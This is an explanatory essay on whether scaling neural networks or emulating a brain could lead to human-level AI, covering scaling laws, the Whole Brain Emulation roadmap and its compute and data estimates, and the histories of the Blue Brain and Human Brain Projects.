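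Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, had already complained that making these machines larger and running them longer usually didn't help much. They reissued the book in 1988 with an epilogue about the new networks. In Papert's summary, the epilogue argued that connectionist theory "might be built on quicksand" because it rested on toy problems and nobody had shown that performance would hold up at realistic sizes. He compared networks to brute-force search programs and wrote that both "scale very badly".

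The epilogue criticized the symmetry network in particular, and the numbers in the 1986 paper show why. For a row of six, training took 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns, or 91,200 presentations. The network also relied on weights in the ratio 1:2:4 so that each arrangement on one side would produce a different total. A row of 100 would need 50 such weights on each side, with the largest about 560 trillion times the smallest.

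But the network needs those weights only because it has just two hidden units. A larger network could have two hidden units for each of the 50 mirror-image pairs, one that fires when only the left member is on and one that fires when only the right member is on. If any of these 100 units fires, the row isn't symmetrical. All the connections can then have weights of 1 or −1. A larger network solves the problem here, although this doesn't prove that training would find this solution.

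Parity is a harder case, in which a network has to learn whether an odd number of inputs is on within some unknown subset. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all input patterns, so a rule whose subset is off by one input does no better than guessing, and the error gives almost no information about how to adjust the weights. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) uses this to prove that certain deep learning algorithms fail. It measures how well one randomly chosen rule predicts another, which for parity over n inputs falls as 1/2ⁿ. Other algorithms learn parity easily by solving a set of linear equations. The obstacle also depends on how the network is trained. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that correcting the weights after individual examples can succeed on parities, even with some noise, where correcting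 them by the average over all examples fails.

Minsky and Papert were therefore right that some training methods fail on some tasks that look simple, and right in 1988 that nobody had shown what would happen at scale. But they wrongly expected that, in the tasks people care about, being partly right would help just as little. In language and vision, it usually does help. A network that has learned only that "the" tends to come before a noun already predicts the next word better than one that has learned nothing, so training can improve it gradually.

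### What doubling a network does

By 2020 there were measurements. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the error fell along smooth curves, some of which held across more than seven factors of ten. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the curve for size was

L = (N₀/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), and N₀ is a fitted constant of about 88 trillion. L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next.

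Doubling N multiplies L by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so the error falls by roughly 5%. Doubling a model with a billion weights lowers L from about 2.38 to 2.25, which means the typical probability (geometric mean) it gives to the right next word rises from about 9.3% to 10.5%. Halving the error would require a network about 9,000 times larger.

Whether this is scaling "very badly" depends on what one expected. The returns are poor, and would have been hopeless without the enormous fall in the price of computing. But they have been steady and predictable, which the 1988 critics thought nobody could count on. This predictability gave companies a reason to pay for networks far larger than any they had tried.

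The first formula had two faults. It has no floor, although no model can predict text perfectly, and it led developers to build models that were too big for the amount of text they trained on. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a better one:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

D is the amount of training text, counted in words and pieces of words. The 1.69 is an estimate of the error that would remain however large N and D became. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion of these words and pieces, which gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling only the weights cuts the middle term by 21% but the total by less than 1%. Doubling both the weights and the text lowers the total by about 2.4%. Later researchers reanalyzed the data and got somewhat different constants. Chinchilla outperformed a DeepMind model four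 times its size that had used about the same amount of computing, because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text.

These laws are curves fitted to experiments, and no theorem guarantees that they hold. They also don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given error. A 1% improvement in predicting words might mean slightly better spelling or, occasionally, a correct step in a proof.

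### How training has changed since

The laws describe only training by next-word prediction. Developers still start with that but have added other stages. In 2022 OpenAI described a method in which people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model then trains to produce answers that the second network scores highly. When the task was following instructions, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

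From 2024, developers also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes out its reasoning, a checker marks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI reported that its first such model, o1, improved with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. The strongest results of 2025 and 2026 come from networks trained in several stages, so the formulas of 2020 and 2022 cover only part of what produced them. Developers are still scaling, but now they scale several things at once. This kind of reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check.

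### When decades of failure count as evidence

In 2008, four years before AlexNet, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, by which he meant not yet succeeding. He didn't think this fact alone justified any particular conclusion. He was objecting to the sales pitch that people should try neural networks because symbolic AI had failed. By that reasoning, the failure of any approach would be evidence for every other approach, including those that had failed for just as long.

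A failure counts against an idea to the extent that the idea predicted success by then. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1/2 chance that neural networks will produce general intelligence once computing power passes some threshold, and a 1/2 chance that they never will. The threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 16 factors of ten. Computing power then grows by eight factors of ten, and networks still haven't produced general intelligence. This rules out half of the possible thresholds, so the probability that networks will ever work drops from 1/2 to 1/3. That is a real loss of confidence, but far from a refutation. If symbolic AI has the same starting odds and the same record, its probability drops by the same amount, so the failures give no reason to prefer either approach.

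On these numbers, Yudkowsky was slightly too dismissive of the record as evidence against each approach, but he was right that it couldn't be used to choose between them. The record was also weaker evidence than "30 years" suggests, because for some of that time hardly anyone was training networks with hidden layers.

People can also use "it just needs more computing power" to excuse any failure indefinitely. The claim becomes serious when its supporters say what should improve as computing power grows. Minsky and Papert's 1969 complaint was the right sort of evidence because it addressed whether larger machines did better, and it was largely correct for one-layer machines. When data and hardware later allowed a comparable test of many-layered networks, they passed. Symbolic programs also had faster computers, but these did little to relieve the bottleneck where the programs depended on people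 writing down knowledge by hand.

Yudkowsky's caution about the evidence held up better than his expectations did. In a 2023 interview, he said GPT-4 had gone further than he thought stacking more transformer layers would lead, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually outperform the alternatives. He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds them back. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, specialists spent years encoding human knowledge, but programs that relied on large amounts of search or learning did better than theirs.

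The four fields show a pattern, but Sutton picked cases where the general method won and doesn't count general methods that used a lot of computing and failed. His lesson also isn't specific to neural networks. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, with little learning. Minsky and Papert had taken nearly the opposite view, that significant learning at a significant rate "presupposes some significant prior structure". They were partly right, since modern networks use structure that people designed, such as convolution and attention. But it's far less structure than most experts in vision or language once thought necessary, and nearly everything else in the network comes from training. Sutton would consider building in "how we think we think" a mistake, so his essay is a poor argument for imitating the mind, even though the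 winning programs in several of his examples are loosely modeled on the brain.

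## The case for copying a brain and what it would take

Brain emulation needs no theory of how people think, so Sutton's objection to building such theories into programs doesn't apply to it. After a workshop at Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the idea into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which people in the field still use as their starting point.

### The argument for copying

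Sandberg and Bostrom list their assumptions separately. Put together, they make roughly this argument:

1. A human brain is a physical system, and its activity produces intelligent behavior.
2. A computer can calculate what the brain does, or at least everything that affects behavior.
3. At some level of detail coarser than atoms, a model can leave out everything smaller and still behave as the brain does.
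4. People can measure a brain at that level and work out how its parts affect one another.
5. Someone can build a computer powerful enough to run the resulting model.
6. So people can build a machine that behaves as intelligently as a person.

The conclusion is only about behavior. The workshop set aside whether the copy would be conscious or the same person as the original.

The claim about computers rests on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory, can compute anything that a physical process can. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even if the thesis is true, the calculation could be too slow to be useful.

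Much more depends on whether a model can stop at some level of detail. A programmer can predict what a computer program will do from its bits, without following the currents in the chip. Turbulent water can't be modeled this way, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like turbulence. One reason to worry is that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision. But brains keep working despite a good deal of internal noise, which suggests that most tiny disturbances die out. An emulation also only has to stay within the range of what the original brain might have done, rather than predict its every move.

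The argument is attractive because nobody has to understand intelligence first. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a new machine can run an old video game by imitating the old machine's chips. The programmer who writes the emulator doesn't need to know how the game works. But the programmer has a complete copy of the game and a manual for the chips, and neuroscientists have no equivalent of either for any brain.

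For AGI, the copy need not be of anyone in particular. It would be enough to reach what the roadmap calls a "species generic" emulation, which has the full range of human behavior and can learn as people do. Keeping one person's memories and skills is a harder target. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first emulations to be generic anyway, because teams will have to pool data from many individuals. (Schons led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.)

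### From a brain to a program

The roadmap's plan has six main steps.

1. Preserve the brain. Chemicals fix the tissue so that its fine structure survives handling.
2. Scan it. Machines cut the brain into very thin slices and image each one with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometers across, so the workshop wanted image points 5 nanometers wide in slices 50 nanometers thick. This destroys the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a living one would be much harder.
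3. Trace the wiring. Software corrects distortions, fills in damaged areas, follows each fiber from slice to slice and finds the synapses.
4. Assign properties to each neuron and synapse. The model needs to know what type of cell each neuron is, how easily it fires, and how strongly each synapse acts. A grayscale picture shows little of this directly, so someone has to infer it.
5. Run the model, with rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.
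6. Give it a body and surroundings, either simulated or robotic. The roadmap estimates that a detailed simulation of human muscles needs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, and a convincing environment several times as many. Both are small next to the brain itself. A new emulation might still need time to learn to use its unfamiliar body.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers to keep improving whatever happened to emulation, because other customers wanted better computers. They found it much harder to forecast progress in inferring brain function from images, since few people worked on it and it had little commercial use.

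### Levels of detail

The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels, from abstract mental modules (1) to quantum interactions (11). For eight of them, it estimates the storage and the operations per second that a human brain would need. It also estimates when a million dollars would buy enough processing power, giving an earlier year if prices follow the trend for supercomputers and a later year if they follow the trend for ordinary computers.

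| Level | What the model adds | Operations per second | Storage (terabytes) | Year for $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Spikes, and the changing state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in many parts of each cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044–2087 |
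| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project worked at about level 5. Level 6 takes ten million times as much computing as level 4, so even the majority view leaves the amount of computing needed extremely uncertain.

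A trade-off that isn't obvious from the table weakens the claim that nobody needs to understand the brain. Physicists understand how molecules move, so a level 10 model would need very little theory of the brain, but no foreseeable computer could run it. Each less detailed level needs less computing because it replaces details with a summary of what they do, but someone has to know that the summary is right. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves say that emulation requires a broad understanding of low-level processes and enough understanding of high-level ones to test the result.

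The supercomputer forecast was too optimistic. The roadmap's earlier date for getting 10¹⁸ operations per second for $1 million was 2019. The first machine to reach that speed on the standard test, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million.

### A simple spiking neuron

Level 4 models often use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

- V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it is changing.
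- V_rest is the voltage the cell settles at when nothing is coming in, typically about −70 millivolts.
- −(V − V_rest) is the leak. It pulls the voltage back toward rest, and it pulls harder the further away the voltage is.
- I is the current coming in through the synapses. Excitatory synapses add to it and inhibitory ones subtract from it, each according to its strength.
- R is the resistance of the membrane, which determines how much a given current moves the voltage.
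- τ is a time constant, often about 20 milliseconds. A larger τ makes the cell respond more slowly.

The model pairs the equation with a rule: when V reaches a threshold, say −50 millivolts, it sends a spike to the neurons downstream and resets V, here to −70 millivolts.

A computer works this out in small steps. With steps of one millisecond and τ at 20 milliseconds, each step changes V by a twentieth of the right-hand side. If a steady input makes R·I equal to 30 millivolts, the first step raises V by 1.5 millivolts. The second raises it by 1.425, because the leak has begun. V passes the threshold on the 22nd step, so the cell fires about 45 times a second. If R·I is only 15, V levels off at −55 millivolts and the cell never fires.

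Because of the leak, the effect of a brief input falls to 37% of its initial size after 20 milliseconds and to 5% after 60. Two weak inputs can therefore fire the cell if they arrive together but fail if they arrive 60 milliseconds apart. The equation leaves out the shape of the dendrites, the variety of ion channels, and the chemicals that change how cells respond. It also leaves out learning, unless the modeler adds a rule for changing the synapses.

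### The arithmetic for a human brain

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has 10,000 synapses, the brain has 860 trillion synapses. Updating each synapse 1,000 times a second, at the roadmap's figure of 10 operations per update, takes 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Updating the neurons adds about a ten-thousandth of that.

This is almost nine times the roadmap's total for level 4, although the assumptions are nearly the same. The roadmap's figures of 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations and 1,000 steps multiply to 10¹⁹, but it prints a total of 10¹⁸. AI Impacts (2015), a research group's survey of such estimates, repeats the lower figure. A factor of ten is small compared with the spread of published estimates, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ in the survey. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10¹⁹ for a human-scale simulation, in line with the corrected total.

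Storing a human brain's synapses at 8 bytes each, the figure used in the roadmap, would take about 7 petabytes. Schons estimates that a simple human-scale simulation would need about 20,000 graphics processors, and AI companies already run larger clusters.

A program can also save computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, since little happens at a synapse between spikes. If neurons fire once a second on average, the program could process 860 trillion arrivals a second instead of a thousand times as many updates. But each spike has to reach about 10,000 other neurons, many of them on other chips, so memory and the links between processors limit these simulations more than arithmetic does.

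In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120 of real speed, taking ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain time. It averaged only 600 synapses per neuron, and the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is much too coarse to show individual cells. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran 100 billion simplified neurons with a quadrillion synapses on 27 ordinary processors, and one simulated second took 50 days. His program saved memory by generating each connection when it needed it, so the wiring was not copied from an actual brain.

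### Why data is the bottleneck

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the main barrier is a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Computers have improved enormously since 2008, but data on how neurons behave has remained scarce.

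Recording neural activity is the weakest part. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once with single-cell, single-spike resolution. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. They mostly rely on calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein glows when a cell is active. This usually produces 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to show many individual spikes, and the sessions last minutes or hours. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but only for a few thousand cells. In a mouse, the best imaging reaches about a million neurons, roughly 1% of its brain. Neurons also communicate through hundreds of chemical signals, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of them.

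Mapping has advanced further. Researchers have complete connectomes of worms and adult fruit flies. They have also reconstructed a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, although people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But most of these maps show the shape of neurons and little molecular detail, so they leave much of step 4 undone.

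Models of worms and flies already reproduce a few behaviors. Their main weakness is that nobody knows the right values for most of their parameters, and observing the brain for longer may not reveal them. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and neuron C fires whenever they do. The synapse from A might be three times as strong as the one from B, or the other way around, and C would behave identically. To find out which, an experimenter has to fire A alone and see what C does. Optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, allows this kind of test. Zanichelli and colleagues consider such experiments essential because real circuits are full of feedback, and many different parameter values can fit the same recording.

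This makes it harder to copy a brain without understanding it. A complete copy might work even if nobody knew why, but if the copy is incomplete, the modelers have to guess the missing values, and they need a theory to guess well. If the copy then doesn't work properly, they also have to find out which of its trillions of values are wrong. According to the report, the field still has no standard tests for this. Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation has to include, either.

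### From fly to mouse to human

Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for the animals they studied:

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Largest map of wiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm | 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 0.08 | Whole brain scanned, tracing under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 | About 1 mm³ |
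| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million | About 1 mm³, mostly unchecked |

A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but about 10,000 times the brain volume, and the amount of scanning depends on volume. At a resolution of 10 nanometers, a cubic millimeter contains 10¹⁵ image points. Before compression, at two bytes per point, a scan of a mouse brain takes up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and a scan of a human brain more than 2,000 times that.

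Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would mean spending about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. Checking one rodent neuron by hand now costs about $1,000. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a tracing program called PATHFINDER, which Schons says reduces this work about 80-fold. If that holds across a whole brain, the cost would fall to between $90 million and $260 million.

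Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of animals with under a million neurons could plausibly arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Schons estimates three to eight years for a fly or fish. If that succeeds, he suggests about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) gives similar dates, but it isn't an independent estimate because one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report.

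The human budget looks low even by Schons's own numbers. Elsewhere in the essay, he scales up the cost of a mouse connectome and estimates that the first human one would cost about $100 billion, not including the work of building a model. His figure for the whole emulation therefore depends on mapping becoming much cheaper than that.

Recording neural activity is further behind. Imaging a million neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements a second. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 700 times as many measurements for a mouse and 860,000 times as many for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that data collection has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, reaching the mouse target would take about 40 years and the human target about 85. Even at the faster pace they report for neural recording since 2008, roughly a hundredfold in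 17 years, the targets would take about 24 and 50 years. Light also scatters in tissue, which limits how deep microscopes can image.

Emulators hope to avoid the problem by predicting what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, all of which they can study in dead tissue. They would learn the relationship in small animals, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply it to mice and people. One group has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and scanned the same fish's brain, for more than $10 million. Schons calls the general approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, yet his dates for mice and humans depend on it. If it fails, modelers would still have to guess how most of the cells behave, even with a complete human connectome.

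### Measurement as the limit

"Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, proposes judging brain models by the measurements behind them. A digital twin here is a model of one living person's brain that researchers keep updating with new data from that person. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes the review's main proposal, a "measurement-defined emulation scale". The scale links how faithful a model can be with the resolution and completeness of its measurements and how often researchers can renew them. A model's place on the scale doesn't depend on how many neurons it simulates, so the Fudan simulation, with 86 billion, would rank far lower than it would by neuron count.

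Zhang and colleagues propose combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI of the whole brain. The microscopy would show the detailed wiring, the statistics would fill in the rest, and the MRI would fit the result to one person. This seems a sensible way to build a medical model, which can be useful if it predicts how a patient will respond to a treatment. But nobody has tested at human scale whether a brain with mostly statistical wiring could reason or learn.

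A digital twin is in one way a more demanding goal than an emulation built to reach AGI, because it has to follow a living person through learning, aging and disease, which requires measuring the brain repeatedly. An emulation for AGI could be built from a single dead brain or from data pooled across many. But it would still need measurements detailed and complete enough to make the copy work, and no one has those yet, even for a worm.

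## The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded the two best-known attempts to simulate a whole human brain. Blue Brain ran from 2005 to 2024. The EU-funded Human Brain Project, which involved about 500 scientists, ran from 2013 to 2023. Critics of emulation often cite them because neither succeeded in simulating a human brain. But neither tried to copy a particular brain, so how much they count against emulation depends on why they failed.

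### The ten-year promise

Markram became known for recording from pairs of connected neurons in slices of rat brain, which let him study how synapses strengthen and weaken. In 2005 IBM contributed a Blue Gene supercomputer, and his group began modeling a neocortical column, a tiny cylinder of about 10,000 neurons that he regarded as the repeating unit of the cortex. In *Out of the Blue*, Lehrer (2008) quotes him as saying that the column ran and "now we just have to scale it up". He also predicted that the computer would be talking within ten years.

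Markram made the promise famous in July 2009, when he told a TED audience in *A brain in a supercomputer* (Markram, 2009) that it was possible to build a human brain, saying "We can do it within 10 years". He said that if he succeeded, he would send a hologram to give a talk. He also said that simulating the cortex took only a handful of equations and a very big computer, with about one laptop's worth of processing for each neuron.

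His own figures made the date look doubtful. A human brain has more than eight million times as many neurons as the column. The fastest computer of 2019 was several thousand times as fast as Blue Gene, Blue Brain's first machine, so it would have simulated a human brain in the same detail about a thousand times slower than Blue Gene simulated the column. Orbiter (2019) noted on the tenth anniversary that no hologram had arrived. Markram later said in National Geographic's *Will We Ever Simulate the Brain?* that he was partly to blame for people expecting a model that would speak.

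### The quarrel over a cat

In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation bigger than a cat's cortex. It had about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, according to Modha (2009), and ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time on 147,456 processors. He predicted that a simulation of human size might run at nearly real speed by 2019. (The Fudan simulation reached that size in 2024 but ran far slower.)

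Markram wrote angrily to IBM's chief technology officer, with copies to reporters, and called the announcement a scam. His technical complaint was that Modha used "point neurons", which have no branches and no detailed ion channels. He said they were missing 99.999% of the brain, according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), which took the remark from the New York Times.

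He was right that having as many neurons as a cat doesn't make a program anything like a cat, but Modha had already said so. Modha wrote that his cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he corrected journalists who called it a cat brain. His team won the Gordon Bell Prize for the work, but that prize is for high-performance computing, and getting so many processors to share one simulation was a real achievement in that field.

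The accusation also raised the question of whether Blue Brain was any different. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say they are like a brain, and asked how people could know that Markram wasn't doing the same. Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic than Modha's, but the project had no clear criterion for success. Sejnowski (2010), in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, observed that the activity in both simulations looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like a cat's behavior, because neither had senses or muscles. He suggested comparing the two models directly to find out how much function the simpler neurons lost.

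### Rebuilding a piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain's first comprehensive account of its cortex model came out in the journal *Cell* in October 2015, ten years after the project began. The method went roughly like this:

1. Record from neurons in slices of young rats' brains, trace their shapes, and sort them into types. The team ended up with 207 types, based on shape and electrical behavior.
2. Build a model of each type. Each model neuron has hundreds of small compartments, and equations work out the voltage in each compartment from its ion channels.
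3. Fill a virtual block of cortex with these neurons, at the densities found in real tissue.
4. Find the places where one cell's axon comes close to another's dendrite, and put synapses at some of them. Nobody had a wiring diagram of the cortex, so the team chose the contacts by rules that matched the available statistics.
5. Set the strength and timing of each synapse. For pairs of types that nobody had recorded from, the team extrapolated from pairs that somebody had.

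The finished block represented about a third of a cubic millimeter and had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, or about 1,200 synapses per neuron. A real neuron has far more, because most of its inputs come from outside a block this small.

When the team changed the simulated calcium level, the block switched between waves of synchronized firing and irregular, uncoordinated firing. It also reproduced several results from experiments on brain slices and living animals, although the team had not adjusted it to fit them.

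This was good evidence that the pieces worked together sensibly, but weaker evidence that the fine detail mattered. Frégnac (2021) points out in *How Blue is the Sky?* that much simpler large models also produce spontaneous waves, and that different combinations of excitation and inhibition can produce the same spikes. Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who reviewed the 2015 results, proposed a stricter rule under which modelers would add a biological mechanism only if a trained observer could see the difference it made to some measurement. By that test, much of the detail was probably irrelevant to some of the model's main predictions.

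Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* lists a later, larger model of rat cortex, released in 2023, with over 4 million neurons and 14 billion connections. A smaller model, of 14,000 neurons in the mouse thalamus, reproduced patterns of activity from both waking and sleep. Both models covered only part of a brain and had no body, so researchers could not compare their behavior with that of a rat or mouse.

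### The Human Brain Project and the revolt against it

In 2009 the European Commission began planning research "flagships" worth at least €1 billion each, partly because it feared that European industry was falling behind in computing. Stefan Theil tells the story in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. In January 2013 a jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, chose Markram's project and one on the material graphene from six finalists. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields.

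The grant proposal promised to provide computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Markram went further and said the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain, cell by cell, within a decade.

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the project's research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. That July, more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, which soon had more than 800 signatures. They complained that the project was too narrow in its approach, badly managed, and partly off its scientific course. They threatened a boycott and asked for a review of the science and management, and for an independent steering committee, before the Commission approved the next round of funding.

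The project's board appointed 27 scientists to mediate, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. Their March 2015 report found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that some board members' own projects benefited from its decisions. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards that he reported to. The mediators blamed the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" and told it to set fewer, achievable goals and bring back the research on cognition.

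The board had already voted in February to replace the three-person committee with a larger body, which ended Markram's time in charge. The project then moved away from simulating a whole brain and toward databases, brain atlases and software for other researchers. Markram had described the project in similar terms before the award. Frégnac quotes him as saying in 2011 that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped, something like a telescope that scientists could book for half a day.

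The project also received less money than planned. Miryam Naddaf reports in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* that it was supposed to get €1 billion and received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. Member states and their institutions were meant to contribute about half the budget, but few had committed any money by 2015. The €393 million shortfall can't explain why the project didn't re-create a human brain, though, because Schons's estimate for a single human connectome, made a decade later with better technology, was about $100 billion.

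### What the Human Brain Project delivered

The Commission asked five outside experts to assess the project after it ended. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, judged it a scientific success that had changed several areas of brain research. They had plenty to point to:

- An atlas of the human brain maps more than 200 areas and deeper structures, and includes one brain reconstructed at nearly cellular resolution.
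- EBRAINS, an online platform with about 160 tools and over 1,000 datasets, had more than 8,000 users by the time the project ended. The Commission has given it another €38 million, to last until 2026.
- Two neuromorphic computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, which use brain-like hardware to run networks of spiking neurons, became services that outside researchers can use. BrainScaleS runs small networks about 10,000 times faster than biology.
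- Models of individual patients' brains are meant to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. A French trial with 356 patients was testing them, and its results were still pending in 2024.

The panel was not entirely detached, since all five members had taken part in earlier reviews of the project and the interviewees they name were among its leaders. They still found the work on brain-inspired AI fragmented, with little direct impact on the uses the proposal had foreseen, and thought the robotics work lacked an overall strategy. Their favorable verdict seems fair for the aims the project adopted after 2015. It doesn't apply to the original goal of simulating a human brain, and they wrote that work on bridging the gap from cells to behavior was "still in its early phase".

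The epilepsy models are the project's most promising medical result, but they are far from cell-level copies. The software behind them, The Virtual Brain, represents large populations of neurons by their average activity. Most participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought an emulation would need finer detail than that.

Cell-level simulation was still too slow to study learning. According to Pipa and colleagues, supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network. At three minutes per simulated second, simulating one day would take six months. An AGI would need many simulated days to learn new work.

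### How Blue Brain ended

Blue Brain had separate funding from the Swiss government and continued under Markram until the end of 2024. By then its goal was to model a mouse brain. In 2019 it produced a statistical wiring plan for a mouse's neocortex, with 10 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines success as having overcome most of the obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. The planned whole-brain model was to be detailed for most regions and simplified for those scientists know less about.

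In its closing statement, Blue Brain said it had completed its mission by developing the main algorithms for "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain". The word "copies" is misleading because, by the project's own account, the models capture average information and are not exact twins of a specific brain. They therefore aren't emulations by Zanichelli and colleagues' standard. Blue Brain left a great deal that others can use, including about 300 papers, 18 million lines of code and the models. In 2025, a nonprofit foundation took over making them available.

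### Why neither project produced a brain

The lack of data would have stopped both projects even if they had been run well. Seung noted that Blue Brain had good models of neurons but no connectome, so it had to wire them together by chance and rule. Researchers had already found exceptions to the rule, and if the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be wrong too. For the roundworm, researchers had a connectome but no good models of the neurons. This explanation counts against emulation more than any of the others, because the shortage persists. But it's a reason to expect emulation to be slow and expensive, not to think it impossible.

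The method was also at fault. Markram wanted to build upward from cells and see what emerged, and many neuroscientists objected that this would teach them nothing about thinking, just as copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would tell you little about its software. This is a good objection to the projects as neuroscience but a weak one to emulation as a route to AGI, which only needs the copy to work. The problem for AGI is that Blue Brain assembled a typical brain from average parts instead of copying a particular one, and nobody knows whether a brain built that way would think.

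Averaging also made it hard to tell whether the project was succeeding. Frégnac contrasts the project with the Moon landing, where success meant bringing the astronauts back alive, and says nobody had defined an equivalent for either brain project. Without one, a disappointing simulation could always be treated as a reason to add more detail. Researchers emulating a worm or a fly can partly avoid this problem by comparing the program with the animal, although it is a separate question whether a complete wiring diagram would be enough to reproduce the animal's behavior.

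Poor governance clearly harmed the Human Brain Project by driving out laboratories, causing a year or more of argument and leaving lasting distrust. But it is almost no evidence for or against emulation, and it doesn't explain the missed goal very well. The project had eight years under new management and used them for other things, while Blue Brain had two decades under one leader and didn't reach the goal either.

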